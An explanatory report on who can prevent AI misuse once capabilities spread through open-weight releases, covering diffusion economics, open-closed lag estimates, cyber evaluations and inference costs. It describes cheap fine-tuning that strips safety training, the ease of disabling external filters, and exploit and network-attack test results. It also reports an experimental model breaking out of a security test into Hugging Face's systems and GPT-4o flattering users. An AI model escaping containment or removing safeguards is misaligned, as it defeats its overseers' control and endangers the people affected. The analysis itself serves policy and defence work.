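# Who can still prevent AI misuse once frontier capabilities become cheap and downloadable

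## What it means for an AI capability to become a commodity

AI misuse is the deliberate use of an AI system to do harm, such as breaking into a computer network, planning how to make a pathogen or producing a fake nude picture of a real person. The companies that build the most capable systems, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, guard against it by training their models to refuse some requests, monitoring how customers use them and closing the accounts of people who break the rules. These measures affect only people who use those companies' models.

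New abilities usually appear first at the frontier, the highest capability that any publicly available model has reached at a given date. Other suppliers later match them, and some publish their models for anyone to download. An ability becomes a commodity when several interchangeable suppliers offer it cheaply, so that no single supplier can withhold it. From then on, a determined misuser blocked by one company's safeguard may switch to another supplier. How much harm each party can still prevent depends on how models work, who handles them and how fast abilities spread.

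### Weights, and why a release is permanent

A model consists mainly of its weights, the numbers (billions of them in a large model) that determine how it turns an input into an output. Training is the long, expensive computation that sets those numbers, usually from a very large body of text. Inference is using the finished weights to answer a request. Fine-tuning is a much shorter round of further training on a small set of chosen examples. Developers use it in post-training, the stage after the first large run when they add skills and teach the model to refuse certain requests. Other people can use it to remove those refusals.

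An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, run and modify. Outsiders can use a closed model only through a service that its developer controls or licenses. Many people call open-weight models "open source", but *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) points out that most of these releases leave out the training data and the full code, so outsiders can change the model but cannot rebuild it from scratch. The weights are the part that matters for misuse. Licence terms add little protection. Meta's licence forbade military use, but its models allegedly ended up in Chinese military work.

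A developer can also release a closed model's weights at any time, but nobody can recall them afterwards. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) stress this in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, which the safety organisation Concordia AI wrote with Z.AI, a Chinese company that itself publishes weights. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) compares two OpenAI models. After outside testers found that an April 2025 update made the closed model GPT-4o flatter its users and encourage self-harm, OpenAI restored the previous version. It cannot do the same for gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model with more than three million downloads a month.

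Removing a model's refusals takes little skill or money. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) cites a 2024 experiment in which ten hostile training examples undid a model's safety training at a cost of less than 20 cents. The attack worked on both the open-weight Llama 2 and the closed GPT-3.5 Turbo, because OpenAI sold fine-tuning of that model as a service. A company that sells fine-tuning can at least inspect what customers submit, which nobody does when people fine-tune a downloaded model on their own machines.

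### Who can act, and with what

Several parties stand between the training of a model and the harm someone does with it.

| Party | Its part | What it can do against misuse |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Trains the model and decides whether to publish the weights | Leave out dangerous training data, teach refusals, hold the weights back |
| Host | Runs a model on its own computers and sells access | Filter requests and answers, monitor accounts, ban customers |
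| Deployer | Uses a model in its own product or work | Limit what the product does and which files and tools the model can reach |
| Cloud or chip supplier | Rents out or sells computing power | Check customers, refuse or end service |
| Distribution or payment company | Brings a model or product to users and collects their money | Delist it, block the payments |
| Regulator | Sets duties and penalties for the others | Require safeguards, fine, prosecute |
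| Maintainer of the target | Looks after the software, laboratory supply or institution that an attacker needs or attacks | Repair flaws, screen orders, detect intrusions, restore service |

One company can hold several of these positions. The developer of a closed model often hosts it too, so it sees the requests and can act on them. With an open-weight model, different companies can hold these positions, so Partnership on AI's *Guidance for Safe Foundation Model Deployment* (2024) divides responsibility among the companies that train a model, adapt it, host it and build applications on it. A misuser who downloads the weights and runs them at home takes over the adapting, hosting and deploying, which leaves only the developer, suppliers, regulators and maintainers in the other positions.

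The controls divide in the same way. A model-level control is a safeguard in the weights themselves, such as a trained refusal or a gap in the model's knowledge where the developer removed dangerous data. Whoever runs the model applies deployment-level controls from outside it, such as filters, monitoring, customer checks and bans. A downstream control lies outside the AI system, such as a software patch, a screened DNA order or a blocked payment.

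Publishing a model's weights weakens some safeguards more than others. Whoever runs the model can remove deployment-level controls, and Casper and colleagues call external filters trivial to disable for anyone who has the weights. Trained refusals remain until someone removes them by fine-tuning. Missing knowledge is harder to restore, at least when the developer has removed a whole scientific field. Fixes are also harder to distribute. A host can fix a closed model for all its customers at once, but Tse and colleagues note that a corrected open-weight model helps only where users choose to install it. Downstream controls do not depend on which model the attacker used.

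### How capabilities spread

The usual theory of diffusion starts from the falling cost of training. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, treat it as two conversions, from money into computing operations and from operations into performance. If *i* is the sum a developer invests, *f_h* the conversion that hardware prices allow and *f_a* the conversion that the algorithms allow, the performance *p* of the resulting model is

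*p* = *f_a*(*f_h*(*i*)).

Both conversions improve over time. The computing power a dollar buys in AI chips doubled about every two years between 2006 and 2021. In image recognition, better algorithms halved the operations needed to reach a fixed accuracy about every nine months between 2012 and 2022. Together, these rates cut the price of a fixed result by a factor of about 3.6 each year. One of the paper's examples is close to this rate. Training a classifier to 93% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard set of labelled pictures, cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021, a drop by a factor of about 3.8 a year.

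Improving efficiency has two effects. Under the access effect, a given level of performance takes less money, so more actors can reach it. Under the performance effect, a given sum buys more performance, so the actors with the most money go further than before. Tucker, Anderljung and Dafoe first described both effects for training data in *Social and Governance Implications of Improved Data Efficiency* (2020), and Pilz and colleagues later applied them to computing power. Pilz and colleagues give the example of a large investor, a mid-sized company and an individual, each with a constant budget. At first nobody can train a model with some ability X. As efficiency improves, the large investor becomes able to train one, then the company, and finally the individual, by which time the large investor's models are far ahead.

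A dangerous ability tends to appear first with a few rich developers, who can study it and withhold it for a while. It then tends to spread whatever they do. The leaders' advantage lasts as long as extra performance is still useful. Programs have read handwritten digits with over 99% accuracy since the early 2000s, and further investment barely improves them, so everyone else catches up. If a harmful task has a similar limit, where a model either can or cannot do it well enough, the leader has no lasting advantage over an attacker.

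In its simplest form, the model assumes that actors have only the capabilities they can train for themselves. Published weights break that assumption, because someone who invested nothing gets the full result of the developer's investment on the day of release. Access then depends on how soon any well-funded developer decides to publish. This lag in capability between closed and open-weight models has recently been a matter of months. However, the largest open-weight models still require substantial computing power and expertise to run and fine-tune, so Tse and colleagues expect misuse of these models to come mainly from well-resourced actors.

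### Using the delay

If abilities spread this way, a policy's target matters a great deal. Toner's 2025 essay *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* distinguishes the frontier from a fixed capability. A government can follow the frontier by watching the few developers with the largest computing clusters. Keeping a particular ability, such as helping a novice hack a power grid, away from every terrorist is harder because that ability gets cheaper every year. Toner imagines a world in which a nuclear bomb needed less and less uranium. Inspectors would start with enrichment plants and end up suspecting anyone who owned a large plot of land, since soil contains traces of uranium. Controls on a fixed AI capability would likewise become more invasive and less effective.

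Toner proposes treating the time between an ability's first appearance and its wide availability as an adaptation buffer, during which people know what attackers will soon be able to do and can prepare for it. Developers can lengthen the buffer by delaying the open release of new abilities, which Toner supports. Researchers can also lengthen it by recognising a coming ability sooner, for instance through trials that measure how much a model helps a novice, so that preparation can begin earlier.

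A longer delay helps only if defenders can finish their work in it. Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, works out the odds for a policy that gives selected defenders a model first and the public the weights *τ* years later. Suppose defenders complete their protections at an average rate of *μ* per year and capable adversaries find a substitute elsewhere at an average rate of *λ*, both at random times. The chance that a defender finishes before the adversary has a substitute and before the public release is

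*μ*/(*μ* + *λ*) × (1 − e^(−(*μ* + *λ*)*τ*)).

If defenders need two years on average, adversaries need three months and the defenders get a one-year head start, their chance of success is 11%. An endless head start would raise it only to 11.1%, because the adversaries have other sources. If the defenders also needed just three months, the one-year head start would give them about an even chance. In this model, a slow defender gains far more from speeding up than from a longer head start.

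What the defenders should be doing is the subject of Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024), in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*. They divide the path to harm into five steps: someone develops an ability, it diffuses, someone uses it, the use causes an initial harm, and the harm has wider effects. Most AI safety measures act on development and diffusion. Adaptation takes the spread of the ability as given and acts on the remaining steps. Their example is a criminal who uses a model to write tailored phishing emails to the staff of an arms manufacturer:

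- To avoid the harmful use, the company makes its employees' names and contact details harder to find, and the state makes punishment a credible threat.
- To defend against the initial harm, the company trains its staff, installs warning tools and lets very few people open sensitive files.
- To remedy the effects once the files are gone, it will already have placed false documents among them, which makes the stolen material less useful to a foreign buyer.

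Bernardi and colleagues use "resilience" to mean a society's capacity to keep identifying risks, choosing responses, carrying them out and checking whether they worked. They concede that this process can be slow. Societies took decades to act on smoking after its dangers were widely understood.

### The case for resilience

The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI safety is not a model property* (2024) that preventing misuse would depend mostly on defences outside the model even if no model weights were ever published. A phishing email is an ordinary email that mentions a deadline and asks the reader to open a link. The malicious part is the page behind the link, which the model never receives, so a model could reliably refuse to write phishing emails only by refusing to write emails at all. Narayanan and Kapoor find the same difficulty in biology,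 where most of what a bioterrorist would ask concerns general laboratory work, and in propaganda, where true but misleading stories do more damage than false ones. Defences therefore belong where attackers use the model's output, which for phishing means email scanners and lists of blocked addresses.

They make an exception for sexual images of children, where refusal in the model makes sense because the images are harmful whatever anyone does with them. They also grant that closed models may have an advantage in monitoring, since an analyst who reviews hundreds of requests from one account can judge intent far better than a filter that sees only one. They would therefore require every host, whether of open-weight or closed models, to monitor and report misuse.

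In 2026 Kapoor and Narayanan applied the argument to government policy in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* They call nonproliferation brittle because it depends on a single chokepoint. Open-weight models and wide access to closed ones leave a gap of a few months at most, they write, and a single breakthrough that made training cheaper could close it. To maintain nonproliferation, a government would need to license releases and restrict open weights, and tighten both as capabilities advanced. They prefer computer security as a precedent. Automated tools that find software flaws at a scale no human could match have been freely available for years, and defenders, who have better access to their own systems, have used them well.

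The precedent has limits, some of which Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge. Teenagers could take down major websites for a time in the early internet, and schools, hospitals and power grids are still poorly defended. Resilience also requires many agencies and companies to act together. Kapoor and Narayanan suspect that governments neglect it partly for this reason, and partly because burdens on AI companies are easier to justify than burdens on society at large. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the evidence, current efforts to build resilience against AI are uneven and largely untested. The argument is therefore more convincing about the weakness of restriction than about how well resilience would work.

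### Harms that outrun defence

The main objection to relying on resilience is that defenders may not be able to keep up. Attackers may have a lasting advantage in some fields, and Pilz and colleagues name biotechnology as a likely one. Even a very good protein model may not find a cure for a toxic agent designed with a weaker model. If attack is that much easier than defence, neither the leaders' better models nor a longer buffer will help. Pilz and colleagues conclude that governments may have to stop the most dangerous capabilities from spreading at all, and should prepare the means early.

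The journalist Derek Thompson, to whom Kapoor and Narayanan were replying, adds that AI produces new dangers that its developers do not foresee, and infers that governments may need extraordinary powers over what companies sell. Toner accepts part of the worry. The buffer might be too short to prevent a catastrophe if several threats arrived within a few years of one another, or if someone found a technique that suddenly made models already in circulation much better at hacking. *AI safety is sometimes a model property* (2024), a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor by the lawyer Cullen O'Keefe, argues more modestly that the best place to intervene differs from risk to risk, so a blanket rule for or against safeguards in the model is a mistake.

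Much of this dispute depends on whether an attacker who has the model still needs something else that a defender controls. A bioterrorist needs materials and equipment as well as advice, and Pilz and colleagues recommend controls on laboratory equipment and synthetic DNA for when the knowledge is widely available. If defenders control such a step, they still have a workable defence after the ability becomes a commodity. Otherwise the only defence is to withhold the ability, which works only if the restriction binds every developer who could publish an equivalent. In *China's open AI models are testing America's approach to AI safety*, a *Scientific American* article of September 2026, the Berkeley computer scientist Ion Stoica told Hall that limits on American developers are unlikely to keep comparable abilities from malicious actors elsewhere once capable models are freely available.

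### A formula for leverage

Safety leverage means how much one party's action reduces harm, after counting the people who get the same ability elsewhere. A simple product gives a first estimate:

harm prevented = share of misusers covered × effectiveness × share who cannot switch supplier.

Suppose, for illustration, that a company's safeguards cover 60% of the people who would misuse a certain ability, and stop 95% of their attempts. If none of these people could switch to another supplier, the company would prevent 57% of the harm. If half could switch, it would prevent 28.5% (0.60 × 0.95 × 0.50), and if nine in ten could, it would prevent 5.7%. Stopping every attempt would raise that last figure only to 6%, and covering every misuser as well would raise it only to 10%.

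The third factor shrinks with time. Commey assumes that capable adversaries find substitutes at a constant average rate, using 0.95 per year as an illustration. At that rate, half of them have a substitute after about nine months and nine in ten after about two years and five months, by which time the company in the example would have fallen from 57% to 5.7%. If an equivalent open-weight model were released, everyone able to run it would have a substitute immediately.

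The formula omits several factors that can change its result. It counts all misusers equally, but those who can switch are probably more skilled. If they also do more damage, a safeguard that still stops a tenth of misusers stops less than a tenth of the harm. On the other hand, many casual misusers never look for a substitute, and Commey shows that even a removable safeguard can be worth having because it deters them. The formula also ignores delay. If a misuser needs six months to find another supplier, the safeguard is counted as a complete failure, although maintainers may have repaired the target by then.

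Defenders also lose access when a company restricts a model. In the summer of 2026, an experimental OpenAI model broke out of a security test and got into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers publish models. Hugging Face first tried to investigate with commercial American models, but Hall reports that their safety restrictions blocked the analysis of some of the malicious code, and the company turned to a Chinese open-weight model. Commey finds that restriction gives adversaries an advantage in access exactly when they find substitutes faster than defenders do. That alone does not make release the better choice. Commey also compares four release policies across 2,048 combinations of assumptions, taking into account casual misuse, the benefits of open access and the permanence of release. Strictly controlled access comes out best in 18.3% of the combinations. That share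 varies between 7.7% and 32.3% depending on how wide the assumed ranges are, so it reflects the assumptions more than real conditions. Strict control does best where casual misuse is severe and capable adversaries are slow to find substitutes.

The formula is written from a supplier's point of view. For the maintainer of a target, the last factor is different because an attacker cannot get past a repaired flaw by changing models. Suppose, again as an illustration, that a downstream control covers the same 60% of misusers but stops only 30% of their attempts. If none of them can get around it, it prevents 18% of the harm, about three times as much as the much better safeguard prevents once nine in ten can switch. Attackers can still look for a target that nobody has repaired, so a maintainer needs to estimate the share who cannot find one.

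## How far open-weight models trail the best closed ones

The capability lag limits how long defenders have before anyone can download an ability that first appeared in a closed model. Recent estimates of the lag range from about two to eight months. If defenders finish their work at a constant average rate, as Commey assumes, a team that needs three months on average has a 49% chance of finishing within two months and a 93% chance within eight. For a team that needs two years on average, the chances are 8% and 28%.

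### From many tests to one scale

Testers compare models with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a fixed way of scoring. No single benchmark works for long. The best models soon solve nearly all of an old one, and older models solve almost none of a new one. Few testers run every model on every benchmark either. To get one scale out of such patchy results, they borrow item response theory, which psychologists developed for exams. It treats each model as a student and each task as an exam question. In the simplest version, model *i* has a capability *θ_i*, task *j* has a difficulty *δ_j*, and the chance that the model solves the task is

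*p_ij* = 1 / (1 + e^(−(*θ_i* − *δ_j*))).

A model whose capability equals the difficulty has a 50% chance of success, and one more unit of capability raises that to 73%. A computer then finds the capabilities and difficulties that best fit all the results together. Two models that each took a different test can still share a scale if other models took both tests.

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's testing body, uses this version and reports capability in points, where every 400 points multiplies the odds of success by ten. CAISI (2026) scored DeepSeek V4 Pro, an open-weight model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, at 800 points and OpenAI's closed GPT-5.5 at 1,260. That 460-point gap multiplies the odds by about 14, so on a task that V4 Pro solves half the time, GPT-5.5 should succeed about 93% of the time.

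Testers measure an open-weight model's lag by finding when a closed model first reached the same score. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines 41 benchmarks into the Epoch Capabilities Index. In the scores it used in September 2026, DeepSeek's V4 Pro, released in April 2026, has 149.2 points. GPT-5 was the first closed model to pass that level, with 150.0 in August 2025, so V4 Pro was eight and a half months behind.

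Such a figure measures how long an open-weight model took to catch up with an earlier closed model. Applying it to today's best closed model is a forecast, and that model's lead may last longer or shorter.

### General capability

In October 2025, Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models had trailed the best closed models by an average of 3.5 months since the start of 2023, with a 90% confidence interval of 1.1 to 5.3 months. The lag varied widely. Open-weight models took about 14 months to match GPT-4, but Meta's Llama 3.1-405B was level with the best closed model in the summer of 2024, until OpenAI released o1-mini that September.

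Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight models trailed the closed frontier by four months between January and May 2026. For each day, it took the best open-weight model available and found the last date when the closed frontier was not significantly better. To judge significance, it recalculated the index many times from random resamples of the benchmark scores, and it counted the open-weight model as having caught up if that model beat the closed one in at least 5% of the recalculations. This rule is generous to open-weight models, and the lag grew to six months when Epoch AI required a strictly higher score. The increase from the earlier estimate of three months is weak evidence that the gap is widening, because that estimate was very uncertain and the method had changed.

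Epoch AI also measured the gap in points and found an average of 8. The frontier has gained about 15 points a year since April 2024 by its measure, or 1.25 a month, so 8 points take more than six months. Its later figure of 14 points a year makes that nearly seven. A four-month gap would require 2 points a month. The generous rule behind the four-month figure explains most of the discrepancy, since the strict version gives six months and fits the measured pace. Four months is therefore roughly the time since closed models pulled clearly ahead of the best open-weight model, and six months is the time since they first matched it.

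CAISI estimated that DeepSeek's V4 Pro trailed the best closed models by eight months. It tested the model on nine benchmarks in five fields and placed it close to GPT-5 on a scale built from 16 benchmarks and 35 models. DeepSeek's own results had put V4 Pro level with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and with GPT-5.4, which were about two months old.

The choice of tests accounts for much of this difference. In CAISI's results, V4 Pro did slightly better than Opus 4.6 on three sets of competition mathematics and one of science problems. It was a little behind on graduate-level science questions and on a well-known software-repair test. The large deficits were on three tests that DeepSeek had not reported:

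| Test | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abstract puzzles (ARC-AGI-2) | 46% | 63% | 79% |
| Rewriting programs in another language (PortBench) | 44% | 60% | 78% |
| Hacking challenges (CTF-Archive-Diamond) | 32% | 46% | 71% |

CAISI's estimate of V4 Pro's lag is open to criticism. Outsiders cannot inspect the tasks in PortBench or in the set of ARC puzzles that CAISI used, so they cannot check the result. CAISI gave V4 Pro only some of the hacking challenges and estimated the full score from those. It also gave every field equal weight, so the ARC puzzles, the only test in their field, counted as much as the three mathematics tests combined. A more basic problem is that the method reduces a model to a single number. V4 Pro's results are uneven across fields, so a different mix of fields would give a different lag. CAISI's next assessment of a Chinese model,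 in July, had no abstract puzzles, so the two lags are not strictly comparable.

There are also good reasons to take the result seriously. CAISI fixed its list of benchmarks before it saw any scores, whereas DeepSeek chose which results to publish. Developers cannot train on secret tasks, although such tasks are hard to check. CAISI ran the model on rented computers and reproduced one of DeepSeek's published scores, which makes a faulty set-up unlikely. The lag of eight and a half months from Epoch AI's index, which uses a different set of benchmarks, is close to CAISI's figure. Epoch AI's average lag was shorter partly because of its generous rule and partly because it followed whichever open-weight model was best. In late April, that was Kimi K2.6, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, which scored about 2 points higher than V4 Pro on the index.

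### Hacking

Misuse depends on particular skills, and testers have measured hacking most closely. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* describes two kinds of test run by the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body. One used 70 short tasks, ranging from those suited to a data analyst with little security knowledge to those requiring ten years' experience. Each model had five attempts at each task. GLM-5.2, which Z.ai released in June 2026, did as well as the best closed models from four months earlier. V4 Pro did as well as Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

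The other test, "The Last Ones", was an attack on a simulated company network of about 20 machines. The attack takes 32 steps, and UK AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete it. Over ten runs, GLM-5.2 got as far on average as Opus 4.5, a model almost seven months older. V4 Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had not been at the frontier even when it was new.

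UK AISI estimates that open-weight models trail the best closed ones by four to seven months, down from the six to ten months it measured for open-weight models released between January and September 2025. It gives the network attack test less weight because it has few such networks, and because a model may stall for lack of either hacking skill or the ability to keep to a long plan. UK AISI did not tune its set-up to the open-weight models, so the true lag may be slightly shorter. Those models were also much cheaper to run than the closed models they matched.

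Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* found in October 2026 that GLM-5.3, the successor to GLM-5.2, lagged by six to seven months. This does not show that the narrowing has reversed, because the tests differ. Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* explains that the cyber version of the index includes security benchmarks that the general index omits. The cyber version uses about fifteen benchmarks, most of which test how well a model can write an exploit, meaning code that takes advantage of a flaw in a program. The frontier had also moved in April 2026, when Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that UK AISI had ever seen. When it made its comparison, UK AISI warned that matching February's models did not show that open-weight developers would soon repeat those jumps.

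### Why the numbers disagree

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, by the AI researcher Sebastian Raschka (2026), gives the lowest recent figure. It counts the days since a public closed model first reached the same score on an index from the testing company Artificial Analysis. Moonshot AI published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November 2026, 64 days after Claude Fable 5.1 reached the same score. By 3 December, Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind.

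Neither model had changed in those 29 days. The standing lag is smallest when a new leading open-weight model is released, then grows by a day each day until a better one appears. If every new leader arrived 64 days behind and kept its place for 100 days, the standing lag would range from 64 to 164 days and average 114, nearly twice the lag at release. The lag at release is the right number for working out when a particular ability became downloadable, while the standing lag, which Epoch AI averages, measures how far the best downloadable model trails on an ordinary day.

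The lag also depends on which country's models one counts. Amazon Ergo, the best American open-weight model in Raschka's comparison, was 175 days behind when its weights came out on 1 December. Under a rule that bound only American developers, people could therefore still have downloaded a model about three months more advanced than Ergo.

The effect of the test itself is easiest to see with a single model. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) gives separate results for general capability and for hacking. With an earlier Artificial Analysis index, yaroslavvb (2026), in *How far behind is open-source AI?*, calculated a lag of only 3.4 months. Together with the results from UK AISI and the scores from Epoch AI, this makes six answers for GLM-5.2 at about the time of its release:

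| What the test covers | Tester or analyst | Closed model at a similar level | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| General capability, Artificial Analysis index | yaroslavvb | GPT-5.4 (March 2026) | 3.4 months |
| Short hacking tasks | UK AISI | Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 4 months |
| Hacking benchmarks | CAISI | Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | about 4 months |
| General capability, CAISI's benchmarks | CAISI | GPT-5.2 (December 2025) | about 6 months |
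| Attack on a simulated network | UK AISI | Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | just under 7 months |
| General capability, Epoch Capabilities Index | Epoch AI | Gemini 3 Pro (November 2025) | about 7 months |

The estimated lag doubles from top to bottom, although the model is the same. Even the three measures of general capability range from 3.4 to seven months. Epoch AI found that open-weight models in general were about seven months behind on a test of reasoning about photographs of furniture assembly.

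Some of the spread comes from developers' familiarity with public tests. Epoch AI reports that open-weight models tend to do worse than closed ones on private benchmarks, plausibly because open-weight developers work harder to raise public scores. Z.ai placed GLM-5.2's coding ability between that of Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8, which were at most two months old, but CAISI found it well below the older Opus 4.6 on the private PortBench. The AI researcher Nathan Lambert, in Interconnects' *GLM-5.3* (2026), considers mild tuning to benchmarks standard across the industry. Many companies buy training data for whichever benchmarks they are behind on, and Z.ai's scores directly affect its share price. Lambert still regards the published scores as real. But a misuser's task is seldom on a public benchmark, so private tests are probably a better guide to how much a downloaded model would help.

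All these estimates also leave out closed models that their developers have not released, as Raschka and Epoch AI both note. If OpenAI or Anthropic privately had a model with the same ability months earlier, the technical lead is longer than the measured lag. The adaptation buffer may be longer too, though only people who know about the private model can use the extra time.

### A small average can hide a large gap

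Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 shows why the average lag is a poor guide to the lag in the most dangerous skills. The company put the model online on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish its weights by 27 July. It scored 157.3 on Epoch AI's general index, about 5 points below the best closed model, Claude Fable 5. Raschka estimates that it was 95 days behind when the weights came out.

UK AISI / CAISI (2026) jointly assessed its hacking ability and found a much larger gap. Their main test was ExploitBench, which Carnegie Mellon University built from 41 recent flaws in V8, the part of Chrome that runs the code in web pages. The model gets a vulnerable copy of V8 and the patch that fixes the flaw, and must build the most powerful exploit it can. It earns credit in stages, first for reaching the flawed code and causing a crash, later for reading and writing memory that should be off limits, and finally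 for running any code on the target.

The leading American models earned 76% of the available credit, compared with 32% for Kimi K3 and 24% for GLM-5.2, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. The leading models reached the final stage for 20 of the 41 flaws on average, and Kimi K3 reached it for none. An expert might be able to finish one of Kimi K3's partial exploits by hand, but a novice would have nothing usable.

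The models ranked in a similar order on the simulated network. Kimi K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average, against 28.5 for the leading American models and 11 for GLM-5.2. But it finished the whole attack in one of its ten attempts, while the two best closed models did so in six and seven out of ten. An attacker can try more than once, and if the true success rate were one in ten, ten independent attempts would give a 65% chance of at least one success. Real networks are harder, because this one had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. UK AISI and CAISI conclude that Kimi K3 can attack small, poorly defended company networks by itself once someone has given it initial access.

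These results are preliminary. Moonshot AI's hosting arrangements limited which tests the institutes could run, so their overall hacking score for Kimi K3 comes from ExploitBench alone. No successes in 41 tasks is also compatible with a true success rate of up to about 7%. The advantage did not last long. Epoch AI reports that by the end of October GLM-5.3 had produced working exploits for a different browser, Firefox.

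The comparison also overstates what an ordinary customer can get from the closed models. UK AISI and CAISI tested those models with their outer safeguards off to measure their maximum capability, but the public versions have the safeguards on. Kimi K3, as released, took part in exploit development and simulated attacks. GLM-5.2 also cooperated in CAISI's assessment, refusing most of the openly malicious requests but none of the ten exploit-writing tasks. It answered sensitive biology questions more often than the American models did. A weaker model that cooperates may already be more useful to a misuser who cannot get past a closed model's safeguards.

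Conversely, Kimi K3.1 Pro may be less useful for misuse than its short general lag suggests, because Moonshot AI tried to remove some dangerous skills from the model before publishing the weights.

### How followers catch up

Followers can catch up quickly partly because they know what worked. In September 2024, OpenAI previewed o1, a model trained to reason at length before it answers. DeepSeek published the weights of R1, which works the same way, 130 days later, with a paper describing its training. Followers also need less computing power than the leader did. Epoch AI estimates that Moonshot AI trained Kimi K2.5 with about 6 × 10²⁴ operations, and its rough estimate for GPT-5 is eleven times as many. Kimi K2.5 came within 2 points of GPT-5 less than six months after GPT-5's release. This is the access effect that Pilz and colleagues describe, although copying from closed models could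 also have reduced the computing power needed.

Post-training has become an especially quick way to improve a model. Z.ai made GLM-5.3 from the same base model as GLM-5.2 and only extended the post-training. Much of post-training is now reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks in simulated settings called environments and a program rewards success. Lambert reports that American data companies sell environments to Chinese developers, who may be training on some of the same material as OpenAI and Anthropic, but he says the size of this trade is very uncertain.

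Lambert gives most weight to the timing of releases. He thinks Z.ai probably publishes a model within days of finishing it, while OpenAI and Anthropic take months, partly for testing. Chinese developers can use those months to keep improving their models. If he is right, longer safety testing at a closed developer shortens the measured lag even when followers learn no faster, so a short lag between public releases would be weak evidence of how quickly a follower could reproduce the leader's newest work. The testing is still valuable because it gives the developer time to warn maintainers.

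The most disputed route is distillation, which means training one model on the answers of another. A developer can send a closed model a very large number of questions and train on the replies, without seeing the closed model's weights. In February 2026 Anthropic reported such campaigns against its Claude models. In July the White House science adviser Michael Kratsios accused Moonshot AI of distilling Claude Fable for Kimi K3.

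The Decoder suggests that distillation would explain Kimi K3's uneven results. Anthropic's filters block advanced hacking requests, so training examples collected from Claude would contain plenty of general knowledge and programming but few exploits. A model trained on them would do well on ordinary benchmarks and badly on ExploitBench. This explanation fits the results, but the evidence for it is circumstantial. Fable 5 had been public for only five weeks when Kimi K3 appeared, which left little time for large-scale copying from that model. The pattern also doesn't hold for all Chinese models, since CAISI found GLM-5.2 closer to the frontier in hacking than overall. Another possible explanation is that writing full exploits is harder to learn than the skills most benchmarks test.

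Lambert does not think distillation is the major factor. He accepts that Chinese developers could use it at scale, and points to recent research that extracted closed models' hidden reasoning with simple methods. He is puzzled that American companies have asked the government for help before preventing such extraction themselves.

Closed developers have more control over the lag if followers depend on distillation. A company such as Anthropic can then slow them by detecting accounts that collect its models' answers and by hiding the models' reasoning. If Lambert is right, those measures would gain defenders little time, because a follower cannot copy training environments, or the systems that run them at scale, from a model's answers.

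## What it costs to run a capable model

An open-weight model is free to download, but running it takes computing power. Companies that host models charge by the token, a piece of text about three-quarters of a word long. The cost of a task is the price per token times the number of tokens the model reads and writes, including those used in failed attempts. Anyone who wants to run the model without a host must buy or rent hardware. The price of a given level of ability falls sharply every year, but the hardest tasks are getting more expensive and hardware has recently become scarcer.

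### The price of a fixed level of performance

The price per token of matching a leading model's benchmark score fell between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the score, according to a 2025 Epoch AI analysis of six benchmarks. For GPT-4's score on a set of PhD-level science questions, the price fell 40-fold a year. GPT-4 answered 33% of the questions correctly in March 2023 and cost $37.50 per million tokens. By December 2024, Microsoft's Phi 4 answered 53% correctly and cost 12 cents per million. Epoch AI doubted that the fastest falls would last because they were recent.

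A price per token can mislead, because newer models often reason at length and use many more tokens. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, therefore multiplied each model's prices by the tokens it used, which gave the cost of running a whole benchmark. With prices from April 2024 to November 2025, they fitted the equation

log(cost) = *a* + *b* × score + *c* × time,

where the score enters as log-odds and *c* gives the yearly change in cost at a fixed score. They kept only models that no earlier model had beaten on both score and cost.

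Gundlach and colleagues then separated three causes of the fall in price. Many companies can host the same open-weight model, so its price should stay close to the cost of running it. Prices fell faster across all models than across open-weight ones, which suggests that competition cut profit margins. Hardware for a fixed amount of computing gets about 30% cheaper each year, which accounts for a factor of 1.4 per year. They attribute the rest to better algorithms, a category that includes better training data and more efficient model designs.

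| Yearly fall in the cost of a fixed score | Science questions | Competition mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| All models | 5.3-fold | 11.7-fold |
| Open-weight models only | 4.6-fold | 4.7-fold |
| Part due to competition | 1.2-fold | 2.5-fold |
| Part due to cheaper hardware | 1.4-fold | 1.4-fold |
| Part due to better algorithms | 3.2-fold | 3.3-fold |

Lower margins help only a host's customers, but anyone who downloads a newer model, including a misuser who runs it privately, benefits from the better algorithms. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) adopts the algorithmic estimate of 3.2-fold for science questions, with a 90% confidence interval from 1.5 to 6.8.

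That interval is wide, and the result depends on which models count. Across all open-weight models, including those that were never the best value, the cost of reaching a given science score fell only 1.2-fold a year, and the data are compatible with no fall. Gundlach and colleagues think that developers of the models that were never the best value had other goals, such as speed. Their evidence is weakest for the software engineering benchmark, which is the closest to hacking. They estimate that the cost there fell 4.7-fold a year, but they have only 13 data points, too few to rule out a rise.

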